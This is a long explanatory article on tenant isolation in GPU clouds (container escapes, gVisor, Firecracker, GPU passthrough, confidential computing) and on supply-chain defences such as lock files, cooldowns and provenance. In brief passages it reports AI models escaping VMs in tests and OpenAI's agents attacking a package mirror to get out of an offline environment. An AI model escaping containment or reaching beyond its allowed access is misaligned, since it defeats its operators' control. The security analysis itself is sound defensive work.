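A tenant's container could follow every Restricted rule and still get root on the host through CVE-2025-23266. Those rules limit the tenant's program, but the flaw was in NVIDIA's hook, which ran as root on the host before that program started.

Running the tenant's program as an ordinary user might have helped against CVE-2024-0132. The program used the host's files after the container had started, and the host's file permissions still applied. Those permissions would normally have kept an ordinary user away from root's private files and the control socket, although a tenant who could also choose the program's user group might have got around them.

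NVIDIA can apply least privilege to the hook itself only up to a point, because the hook has to change what a container can access, and a program with that power is already close to root. NVIDIA could have an unprivileged program read the tenant's files and a much smaller privileged program make the changes. The privileged program would still have to check its instructions, but it would have less code that could contain a mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended small protection mechanisms because normal use doesn't reveal unwanted ways in, so somebody has to read the code line by line to find them.

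An attacker with root on a host can use the credentials of every container there. If the host runs ten services with ten narrow accounts, the attacker gets the combined access of all ten. If one service has a powerful account instead, the attacker gets that access too, however narrow the other nine accounts are. Operators can reduce this risk by running services with powerful accounts on separate hosts from services that process requests from untrusted users.

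### What strict permissions cost

The software that sets up GPUs needs elevated privileges. NVIDIA's GPU Operator may have to install a driver in each host's kernel, which a container under the Baseline policy can't do, so the cluster's administrators have to exempt it. If they do this by setting its section of the cluster to Privileged, anyone who can start containers in that section can take over a host. It is safer to give the GPU software its own section and let very few people or programs start containers there.

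Other workloads need only slightly more than Baseline allows. For example, programs that exchange data over InfiniBand often need a capability for locking memory in place, which Baseline doesn't permit. Kubernetes has no standard level between Baseline and Privileged because these needs vary so much between applications, so operators have to write their own policy. An operator in a hurry may instead choose Privileged, which removes every limit, just to get one extra capability.

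The Kubernetes Restricted policy breaks more programs than Baseline does. It bars containers from running as root, so images that do so by default may need new file permissions to work under another user. If an operator also makes the container's root filesystem read-only, AI frameworks may need a separate writable directory for downloaded models and compiled code.

Gund and Maniath suggest preventing programs in temporary directories from running "where operationally feasible". This can break frameworks that load their compiled code from there. It also doesn't stop an attacker from running a script with a Python interpreter already in the container. Kubernetes can report policy violations without blocking them, so operators can find out what a stricter policy would break before enforcing it.

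Permissions also tend to accumulate, because a missing permission causes an error that somebody reports, while an unnecessary one causes no error. Suppose a team gives a service five new permissions each year, stops needing three of them and never removes any. After four years, the service has 12 permissions it doesn't need. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them would prevent this. But if the team forgets to renew one that the service still needs, the service may stop working.

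## Virtual machines and sandboxes as a second barrier

Once an attacker has root on a shared host, narrow permissions do little to protect its tenants. Wiz recommends a strong barrier between tenants, based on the rule "assume a vulnerability". Under this rule, designers assume an attacker has already broken out of a container and ask what would stop the attacker next.

### Judging isolation with PEACH

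Wiz also published PEACH, a method for reviewing how well a cloud service separates its tenants. The reviewer first looks at what customers can send to the service. *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* treats a complex interface as a sign that vulnerabilities are likely. The reviewer then asks whether tenants share the interface, what kind of boundary is behind it, and how well the provider has built that boundary.

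The name comes from five things to check, which Wiz's *Mitigate the risk of isolation escape with the PEACH framework* defines:

- **Privilege:** tenants and hosts have minimal permissions.
- **Encryption:** each tenant's data has its own key.
- **Authentication:** each tenant uses its own key to communicate with the control plane, which validates it.
- **Connectivity:** hosts can't connect to each other unless the tenants involved approve.
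- **Hygiene:** the provider removes leftover secrets, software and logs.

According to Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation*, a well-built virtual machine boundary is suitable for any interface, while a container is usually enough only for a simple one. A service that rents out GPUs lets customers run almost any program, so by this standard it needs VMs. A service that accepts only text prompts has a simpler interface, but it can be more complex than it looks, as with Triton, which also looked like a server that just answered requests.

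Wiz's own example shows why the type of boundary isn't enough to judge isolation by. In 2021 it disclosed ChaosDB, a weakness in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service that could have exposed any customer's data. Customers could run code in a notebook, and Wiz believes that each notebook ran in a container inside a VM. The attack didn't need a hypervisor flaw, because the firewall rules were inside the container, where an attacker with root could change them, and the VM had access to a shared administrator's certificate. With that certificate, the attacker could log in to the service's internal systems and get other tenants' credentials.

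### gVisor and the GPU driver

gVisor, Google's sandbox, puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. When the tenant's program asks the kernel to do something, gVisor redirects the request to the Sentry, which handles it using its own code. The Sentry sometimes needs the host's kernel too, but a seccomp filter limits what it can ask for. An attacker therefore normally needs a flaw in the Sentry and another in the small part of the host's kernel that the filter leaves open.

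GPUs weaken this arrangement because gVisor doesn't have its own version of NVIDIA's driver. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a component called nvproxy that forwards commands to the real driver in the host's kernel. The tenant's program opens what looks like a GPU device file and sends a command. nvproxy copies the command's data, translates any memory addresses and file references that make sense only inside the sandbox, and passes the command to the driver.

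nvproxy forwards only commands on a fixed list, which gVisor's developers compiled by running many GPU programs and seeing what they needed. It also exposes only a few device files, and by default it leaves out the driver's graphics and video features. A driver flaw in a command that isn't on the list is out of the tenant's reach. But if the flaw is in a command that nvproxy forwards, the tenant can attack the host's kernel much as they could from a plain container. nvproxy doesn't check the memory buffers that the card reads and writes directly either. gVisor's developers never intended it to separate GPU programs better than NVIDIA's driver and hardware do, and gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design proposal, lists this as a non-goal.

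gVisor's developers therefore tell users to keep the NVIDIA driver up to date, whether or not they use gVisor. Using gVisor can make this harder, because NVIDIA may change the format of its commands in any release and gVisor works only with driver versions that its developers have added. An operator may have to wait for gVisor to support a new driver before installing that driver's security fixes.

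gVisor's connection to the NVIDIA Container Toolkit is another weakness. According to its documentation, gVisor supports the toolkit's legacy mode, which CVE-2024-0132 affected. Operators who followed that documentation couldn't switch to CDI to avoid the flaw.

gVisor's developers describe the cost for GPU-heavy programs as negligible, because nvproxy does so little to each command. Other work can be slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, measured an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds to open a network connection and 20–40% overhead when reading files in sequence. The agents used models hosted elsewhere, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, so the network delay added at most 1%. The slower file reading would matter more to an inference server. If loading a model's weights normally took 100 seconds, it might take 120 to 140 seconds under gVisor.

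Another approach is to move the GPU driver out of the kernel. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) tested a driver that runs as ordinary processes and found that it added up to 48.2% overhead to general computing tasks. With CHERI, an experimental processor design that enforces capabilities like those Hardy recommended, the average overhead was 6% and the highest 36.6%. Most operators can't use the CHERI version yet because ordinary AI servers don't have CHERI processors.

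### Small virtual machines

Kata Containers runs each container in its own lightweight VM. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) describes this as stronger isolation than gVisor provides, since gVisor still relies on the host's operating system, but says that Kata containers take longer to start than Docker containers.

Amazon developed Firecracker, a minimal program for running small VMs, or microVMs. It simulates only a few devices, so a tenant has less code to attack. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for AI agents, puts its start time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. A 200-millisecond start would add 2% to a ten-second job and almost nothing to an inference server that runs for weeks.

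E2B, which sells Firecracker sandboxes, explains the benefit using Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that an attacker could use to change the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory. Containers on the same host share those copies, so a change in one container could affect all the others. Each Firecracker microVM has its own kernel and copies, so an attacker would also have needed a way out of Firecracker.

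Vercel (2026) runs customers' containers inside Firecracker microVMs and treats the microVM as the security boundary. Its bounty of up to $1 million for breaking the sandbox excluded container escapes that reached only the microVM's kernel. Vercel also avoids the mistakes behind ChaosDB by running its firewall on the host, where a customer's code can't change it, and by letting the firewall add credentials to outgoing requests so that the credentials never enter the microVM.

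### Giving a virtual machine a GPU

The usual way to give a VM a GPU is *passthrough*, in which the host assigns a whole card to one VM. Kubernetes SIGs' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* explains that the host's NVIDIA driver releases the card and a generic driver called vfio-pci takes it over. The VM then loads its own NVIDIA driver.

This closes the path from the tenant to the host's NVIDIA driver. To reach the host, the tenant needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the host's kernel or the hardware. A GPU can read and write memory without going through the processor, so the host relies on a component called an IOMMU to restrict it to the VM's memory.

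A host can also keep some of its GPUs for containers and pass others to VMs. CloudRift's *GPU Virtualization with VFIO, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, and AMD SR-IOV* reports that this works only with NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver. The arrangement is risky if the containers belong to tenants, because tenants can still send commands to the host's NVIDIA driver. A tenant who took over the host's kernel through the driver could also attack the VMs.

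Not all microVM software supports passthrough. According to Depot's *The differences between QEMU microvm and Cloud Hypervisor*, Cloud Hypervisor does, but the microvm mode of QEMU, another program for running VMs, doesn't by default. A proposed change to Firecracker would add basic support. Supporting more devices would also make Firecracker more complex and give tenants more code to attack.

Passthrough gives a tenant the whole card, which is wasteful if the tenant needs only part of it. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can divide some cards into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory and processing units. If a card costs $3 an hour, seven tenants could share it for about 43 cents an hour each.

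MIG separates tenants on the card, but it doesn't give them separate drivers on the host. Tenants in containers all send commands to the same host driver, and tenants in VMs depend on NVIDIA's vGPU manager, the host program that had the flaw CVE-2025-33220. A provider can also use time-slicing, in which tenants take turns on a whole GPU, but this doesn't divide the card's memory. vCluster advises providers that do this to ask what prevents data from leaking between tenants.

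The table compares these options with a dedicated machine, which has only one tenant at a time.

| Option | GPU access | What must fail for a tenant to reach others on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain containers | Host's driver | The container runtime, the kernel or the GPU driver |
| gVisor | Host's driver, through nvproxy | The container toolkit, a forwarded driver command, or the Sentry and then the host's kernel |
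| Kata or Firecracker without a GPU | None | The hypervisor or the host's kernel |
| VM with passthrough | Driver inside the VM | The hypervisor, the host's kernel or the hardware that confines the card |
| MIG with containers | Host's driver | The same as for plain containers, or the card's partitions |
| Divided GPU with VMs | Driver inside the VM, with a manager on the host | The hypervisor, the host's kernel, the vGPU manager or the card's partitions |
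| Dedicated machine | Tenant's own driver | There are no other tenants on it |

### Confidential computing

None of these barriers protects a tenant once an attacker controls the host, as happened with some of NHN Cloud's hypervisors. Confidential computing is meant to protect tenants in this situation. Some recent server processors support it by encrypting a VM's memory with a key that the host's software can't read.

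The customer also needs to know that the VM is running the right software. When the VM starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it. This is called *attestation*. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then sends the key that decrypts the model. The GPU needs similar protection, which NVIDIA's H100 has, or the model is exposed once it reaches the card.

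Encrypted memory would probably have made PwnEscape's leak less useful to an attacker, because other tenants' data would have been unreadable. It wouldn't have stopped the Triton attack, because an inference server has to decrypt its users' prompts to answer them. Attestation wouldn't have caught the Triton flaw either, because the server would have been running the software its operator had approved.

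Data on disk needs separate protection. In October 2025, Trail of Bits, a security company, disclosed flaws in confidential computing systems that used the LUKS2 format to encrypt their disks. Someone with access to the disks could extract confidential data and change the disks' contents.

### How well VMs have held up

SemiAnalysis's audit offers some of the best evidence that VMs help, because the surrounding VM stopped its container escapes. Nanos and colleagues concluded that platforms are much more secure when they put every container in a VM than when they rely on containers alone.

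The auditors didn't attack the VMs themselves, so the tests don't show how well a VM would resist an attacker who also had a VM flaw to exploit. The auditors classify VMs as a bad design when they are the only barrier between tenants on shared hardware. They call this less serious than relying on containers, "but still risky".

Researchers disclosed several such flaws in 2026, including three in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. *KVM-Lücke Januscape* (Dobler, 2026) describes one disclosed in July that let attackers break out of cloud VMs. Another, Zapscape, followed in August. According to Fikar's *Zapscape*, the flaw had been in the code since 2020 and let someone with root in a VM take over the host. People who rent VMs normally have root in them, so almost any customer could have met that condition.

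KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* covers the third vulnerability, from November, which exposed the host's memory. It affected AMD machines with nested virtualisation, a setting that lets a VM run its own VMs. Operators could turn the setting off until they had a patch, but customers who run Kata or Firecracker inside rented VMs usually need it on.

PwnEscape brings the total to four VM-to-host escapes in five months. Many of the providers in SemiAnalysis's audit patched monthly or less often. A provider that patches monthly applies a fix about 15 days after its release, on average. If all four flaws affected such a provider and the delays didn't overlap, it would have been exposed for about 60 of the 153 days from July to November.

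AI may also make VM flaws easier to find. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an AI model escaped from a standard VM three times in a test. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) adds that Firecracker provided some containment, and recommends rapid patching and VMs that expose little code.

As with NVIDIA's driver, the number of known flaws is a poor guide to which product is safer. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products on six measures, including the amount of host code exposed to attack, past vulnerabilities and patching speed. They concluded that no single measure was enough to compare the products.

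### The OpenShell flaws

Some products sold as sandboxes don't give each program its own kernel. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs AI agents in containers and restricts their file access, kernel requests and network connections. On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 18 flaws in OpenShell and the related NemoClaw. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that two of the OpenShell flaws were critical, with scores of 9.9.

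One of them, CVE-2026-65093, let an attacker escape from the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected and classifies the flaw as an uncontrolled search path, in which a program looks for something it needs in a place an attacker can influence. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit had a similar problem in 2025, when its hook loaded code from a tenant's image.

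The other critical flaw, CVE-2026-65083, was in the interface that sets up sandboxes. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) attributes it to an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing access by default avoids this kind of gap. A less severe flaw let attackers bypass OpenShell's network policy.

In late August, within days of the disclosure, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) showed no known exploitation of the escape.

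Turning on GPU access in OpenShell adds another risk because it makes the GPU device available inside the container. This opens the same route to the host's driver as in any other GPU container, although NVIDIA says that all the sandbox's restrictions stay in force.

### When to use dedicated hardware

A separate VM for each tenant is a sensible minimum for a service where strangers run their own code. If tenants also need GPUs, passing whole cards through to their VMs is safer than letting tenants share the host's driver. But a VM is a second barrier only if the attacker has to escape from a container first. A customer with root in a rented VM needs only one flaw, such as Zapscape, to take over the host.

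The provider can add a barrier behind the VM. Firecracker's companion program, the jailer, restricts the Firecracker process on the host in case a tenant breaks out of the microVM. This helps if the flaw is in Firecracker itself. It probably does little against a flaw in KVM or the host's networking code, because the attacker is then already in the kernel that enforces the jailer's restrictions, so a single flaw there could defeat both barriers. The jailer can also have flaws of its own. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes one that allowed files on the host to be overwritten through a symbolic link.

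A dedicated machine removes the risk from other tenants on the host. The extra cost depends on how much of the machine the customer would use. On a server with eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, a customer who needs one would pay $24 an hour instead of $3. A company that trains large models would fill the server anyway, so keeping others off it costs little or nothing. Dedicated hardware also makes sense for a smaller customer whose provider is slow to patch, or whose model or data is valuable enough that an attacker might use an undisclosed VM flaw to steal it.

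A dedicated machine doesn't protect a customer from failures elsewhere in the cloud. The audit's monitoring key and badly configured network partitions could still expose information about that customer. Previous tenants can also be a threat if they left altered software on the server's network card, so Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the card's software and firmware between customers. A provider can reduce the risk further by running the customer's work in a VM on the dedicated machine, so that the customer has root in the VM but no access to the card's management link.

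Providers should choose their isolation model early, because it is hard to change later. According to vCluster, the GPU cloud company CoreWeave first separated customers on a shared Kubernetes cluster. The company later had to build its own Kubernetes service, which took years and a large team.

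## Dependency isolation and patching

A dedicated machine isn't shared with other tenants, but its customer still installs third-party packages. *Dependency isolation* means controlling when third-party code enters a system and limiting what it can reach once inside. A team needs both, because careful checks can miss a bad package that then runs where it can reach all the team's keys, and a team with locked-down servers can still install malware minutes after its release.

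### Pinning exact files

The basic tool for controlling which packages enter a project is a *lock file*, which lists the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. The package manager installs the listed versions instead of choosing the newest ones. According to PyPI, the list should also include a *hash* of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. The command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so PyPI doesn't count its output as a lock file.

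Hashes are necessary because a version number doesn't identify a single file. A release on PyPI can contain several files, such as builds for different operating systems. Until July 2026, someone with a project's publishing token could add a new file to a release that was years old. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. PyPI knew of no attack that used this gap, but a team that pinned only version numbers might have installed a file added this way.

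Pinning only the packages that a team chose directly can increase the risk of receiving a malicious update. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated a year of updates to npm projects and found this effect in projects with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies, which made up about 26% of the GitHub projects in their data. They attribute the result to how npm chooses versions. npm can install several versions of a package side by side, so pinning one copy doesn't stop another package from bringing in a newer one. A Python environment normally has only one version of each package, so the result may not apply to most AI software.

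A lock file avoids this problem by covering every package, but it protects only the finished application. Library developers can't pass their lock file on to people who install the library. He et al. estimate that pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen npm packages would reduce the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. If npm let packages pass on their whole list of pinned dependencies, the reduction could reach 75%.

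Build tools need pinning too. Many GitHub pipelines refer to a tool by its *tag*, a label that the tool's owner, or an attacker who controls the owner's account, can move to different code. PyPI recommends using a specific revision's hash instead.

### Waiting periods and private mirrors

Teams eventually have to update their lock files and decide how new a release they will accept. On 31 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, added one of them to a public project five minutes later. At least 895 public projects upgraded to a malicious version, although npm removed both within three hours, according to Google Cloud.

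A waiting period, often called a *cooldown*, makes the package manager or update tool ignore releases younger than a set age. Dependabot now waits three days by default. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that this is longer than most malicious versions of popular packages survive, without delaying updates more than necessary. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had set a waiting period by the end of April 2026, before three days became the default. Most of them chose seven days.

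Even a short wait before installing new releases would have stopped most known attacks of this kind. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and found that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites an earlier review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week.

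Both samples include only detected attacks, so they probably make waiting look more effective than it is. The March attack on LiteLLM might have lasted much longer if its malware had not crashed people's machines. In *Dependency cooldowns*, Datadog Security Labs also expects patient attackers to write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period ends.

Another objection is that people who wait rely on others to install the malware first, as the title of *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* suggests. This is partly true, since PyPI received 13 reports about the malicious LiteLLM releases from worried users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. But researchers and automated scanners also examine new releases, and would continue to do so if everyone else waited. The article proposes an upload queue, in which the package index announces each release before anyone can install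 it. The index would also notify the project's maintainers, who might then notice a release they hadn't made.

Companies can enforce a wait for all their staff with a private mirror, an internal package index that supplies only releases the company has accepted. This protects even developers who forget to change their laptop's settings. Cloudsmith, which sells this kind of service, points out in *Your upstream is not your friend* that a package that passes a scan on Monday may be flagged by Wednesday, so the mirror should keep checking packages while it holds them. A mirror could also have prevented the torchtriton attack if pip had used no other index and the mirror had taken that package only from PyTorch's developers.

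But a mirror is also shared software connected to the internet. Nanos and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents, working in an environment without internet access, attacked the company's package mirror in May 2026 and got online through it. A mirror therefore needs prompt patches and narrow permissions, like any other exposed service.

### Build jobs without valuable keys

The malicious axios release also reached OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated job for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malware. The job had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the malware probably hadn't stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran, but replaced the certificate anyway. Users had to update their applications by 8 May.

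OpenAI blamed a movable tag and the lack of a waiting period. The job's access to the certificate was also a weakness, because it exposed the certificate to third-party code. It is safer to have one job install packages and build the application without credentials, and a second job sign or publish the finished file without installing anything.

PyPI's *trusted publishing* makes the second job safer by giving a registered pipeline a short-lived token for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. Projects can also require a person to approve the release. However, the second job signs whatever the first one produces, so if malware has altered the application during the build, the altered version will still get a valid signature.

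Developers' machines need the same protection. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes another infection in May, when the company was still introducing waiting periods. Two employees' devices didn't yet have the new settings, which would have blocked the download. The malware took a limited number of credentials from source code repositories those employees could access. Some of the repositories also contained signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace its certificates again.

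### Separating model conversion, loading and serving

Developers often use Python *virtual environments*, directories that each have their own set of packages, so that two projects on the same machine can use different versions of PyTorch. Virtual environments provide no security boundary, because programs in them normally run under the same user account, with access to the same files and network. A malicious package in one environment can read the user's passwords or change the packages in another.

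Real separation requires at least a different user account or a container with its own limited permissions. A sensible arrangement for model files is to convert, fetch and serve them in separate containers that share no keys.

| Job | What it needs | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a pickle file to safetensors | The original file and an empty output directory | Network access or any keys |
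| Fetching an approved model | A key that can read that model | Users' prompts or permission to change stored models |
| Serving | The weights, read-only, and users' prompts | Storage keys, publishing keys or unrestricted outgoing connections |

If a pickle file contains malware, the malware runs in the converter, where there are no keys to steal. It can still tamper with the output, but the output is a safetensors file, which can't contain a function call for the server to run. The fetching job checks the approved file's hash, puts the weights where the server can read them and exits. The server then copies them into GPU memory without needing access to the company's model store.

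A malicious package in the server can still read prompts and weights, but the separation limits where the attacker can go next. Google has seen a criminal group try to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks. This is easier if the software holds keys to other systems.

If the converter handles files from strangers, it should run in a virtual machine instead of a container.

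### How a poisoned release affects two teams

Suppose an attacker uploads a malicious version of a popular Python package to PyPI at 10:00 on a Monday. PyPI removes it 2 hours and 32 minutes later, as it did in the March attack on LiteLLM. One team that uses the package always installs the newest version. Another uses a lock file with hashes, waits seven days before accepting a release, and keeps cloud keys out of its build job.

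| Time | Team that installs the newest version | Team with the three controls | Control that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 11:00: a build starts | Installs the malware, which copies the job's cloud keys | Installs the older file on its list | Hash pinning |
| Monday, 11:30: an update tool looks for new releases | Already has the malicious version | Ignores the release because it is 90 minutes old | Waiting period |
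| Monday, 12:32: PyPI removes the release | The attacker still has the keys, and the 11:00 container image still contains the malware | Has nothing to remove | None needed |
| The following Monday: the release would be old enough | May still be replacing keys and checking for misuse | The update tool finds no malicious release to propose | Waiting period |

The first team's risk depends on how often it builds. If it builds once a day at a random time, it has about an 11% chance of building while the malware is available. If it builds every two hours, it is certain to install the malware.

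Now suppose nobody notices the malware for ten days. The second team's update tool proposes the release after seven days, and a developer accepts it. The lock file now contains the hash of the malicious file, so hash pinning ensures that every build installs it. The malware runs in the build job but finds no cloud keys there because of the third control, which had made no difference until this point.

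The malware also ends up in the container image, which the team deploys that afternoon. For the next three days, the malware runs with the inference server's permissions. Keeping keys out of the build job doesn't protect the server, so the damage depends on which keys the server has and where it can send data.

### Bills of materials, signatures and provenance

When someone discovers a malicious or flawed package, its users need to find every copy. A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components of a finished program, usually in the SPDX or CycloneDX format. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that an SBOM helps users find products containing a vulnerable component, but doesn't record who or what introduced a change or whether anyone reviewed it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes extensions to both formats that cover AI models and datasets.

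To sign software, developers used to have to guard a key for years. Sigstore instead issues short-lived keys linked to an identity the developer already has and records each signature in a log.

*Provenance* is a record of how a file was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies details for this record, such as the system that built the file, the build instructions and the hashes of the file's dependencies. The in-toto framework provides a format for signed statements about each step in a supply chain. A user can check these statements to see whether the expected steps produced the file.

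These records can expose a release that bypassed the project's normal pipeline, as the malicious LiteLLM versions did in March. But users can notice missing provenance only if earlier releases had it, and LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack.

Santos-Grueiro tested an optional rule in the package manager pnpm that refuses to install a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. In a census of attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had any earlier evidence to compare with. The rule flagged 17 of the reconstructed malicious releases, but the attackers could have evaded it in 15 of those cases by using access they already had to add evidence. It also stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing, 14 of them because a maintainer had published a genuine security fix by hand.

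Provenance gives even less protection when attackers control the pipeline that produces it. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes in May 2026. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the attackers used the project's own release pipeline, so the malware had valid SLSA provenance. The provenance accurately recorded that TanStack's pipeline had built the files, so checking it would not have revealed the malware.

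If a program's build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild it from source and compare hashes to check that it came from that source. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that training an AI model doesn't produce exactly the same weights twice, so a matching hash can't confirm that the model came from the training procedure in its record. They also find that SLSA and in-toto can't fully represent a model's ancestry, which may include several earlier models from different organisations.

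### When security fixes can't wait

A waiting period makes sense only if the installed version is safe enough to keep for a few more days, and it may not be once someone publishes a flaw in it. In July 2025, Wiz published a working exploit for the NVIDIA Container Toolkit two days after NVIDIA's bulletin. An operator who waited seven days after the bulletin to install the fix would have been exposed for five of those days to anyone who could copy the exploit.

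Urgent fixes therefore need a way to skip the waiting period. For security updates, Dependabot skips its own waiting period and makes the package managers pnpm and Yarn skip theirs. According to *Package managers need to cool down*, Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, does this more automatically by lifting the wait when the installed version has a published security advisory.

The team should use the faster path only when a source it trusts has issued an advisory. An attacker can describe any malicious release as an urgent fix, so the release's own notes aren't enough. The team should install only the version that the advisory recommends, record its hash and run it first in a build job without keys. These checks can take minutes instead of days.

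Waiting before installing a new release is less useful for software from a Linux distribution such as Debian or Fedora. Anyone with a project's publishing credentials can make a new release available on PyPI in seconds, but a distribution's maintainers normally review and build a package before users get it. Waiting another week would mostly delay security fixes.

### Keeping track of what needs patching

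An SBOM for a container image doesn't include the host's kernel, GPU driver, Container Toolkit or network card firmware, so an operator needs a separate inventory of these on every host. The inventory should record both the installed and running versions, because an old driver or kernel can stay in use until someone reloads the driver or restarts the machine.

Nanos and colleagues publish a list of minimum safe versions, which they update daily from vendors' bulletins, and a free tool that checks a machine against it. They say the best cloud providers install patches with the same automated system they use to set up new clusters. Such a system has to move work off some hosts while the rest keep running. A provider with 1,000 hosts that updates 50 at a time, at an hour per batch, would need 20 hours. Long training jobs may slow this down, because the provider has to wait until each job can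 safely stop.

NVIDIA runs an *embargo* programme that tells participating companies about flaws before they are made public, which gives the companies more time to prepare. Nanos and colleagues recommend that GPU cloud providers join. Otherwise, providers learn about a flaw on the same day as attackers, who may exploit it before the providers have patched it.

The same article questions how long embargoes will remain useful. If a newly released AI model can find a flaw for one researcher, it can probably find it for others. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, has written that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". An embargo can still give a provider time to test an update, even if some attackers already know the flaw. But a long embargo leaves everyone outside the programme without a fix, so the case for it weakens as independent discovery becomes more likely.

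Installing a patch doesn't always remove the flaw. NVIDIA's 2024 fix for its toolkit was incomplete, and the remaining weakness had a different CVE identifier, so a scanner that checked only for the original one would have reported updated machines as safe. Even a test that runs the original attack may miss a new variation, so operators should keep a second barrier in place after they patch.

### Whether AI has increased the number of known flaws

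Nanos and colleagues expected AI tools to have caused a surge in published CVEs. In August 2026 they counted the CVEs per quarter in five products they use in their tests: NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker. They found no clear general change. The Linux kernel was heading for a record month in August, but June had been close to its long-term median, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

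The analysts did find growth in the number of flaws found in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software. AI tools may have found more of these flaws, but the analysts thought wider use and faster development of the software were a simpler explanation. Some of the changes may also have included AI-written code with new flaws.

CVEs also rose significantly more among members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find vulnerabilities with AI, than among similar organisations outside it. This is better evidence of an effect from AI because it includes a comparison group. But members may want to publicise their discoveries, and the analysts admit that they tried many other comparisons and found nothing, so this result could be due to chance.

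CVE counts can also lag well behind discoveries. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, found that security discussions among AI developers had grown far faster than CVE reports. They cite earlier research in which disclosure through vulnerability databases took up to 392 days.

NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September, a month after the analysis, listed 98 flaws in its display driver. Nanos and colleagues had seen no clear change in five products, including the GPU driver, so their finding may already be out of date for that driver. But a single bulletin doesn't establish a trend, and this one doesn't show how many of the 98 flaws were found with the help of AI.
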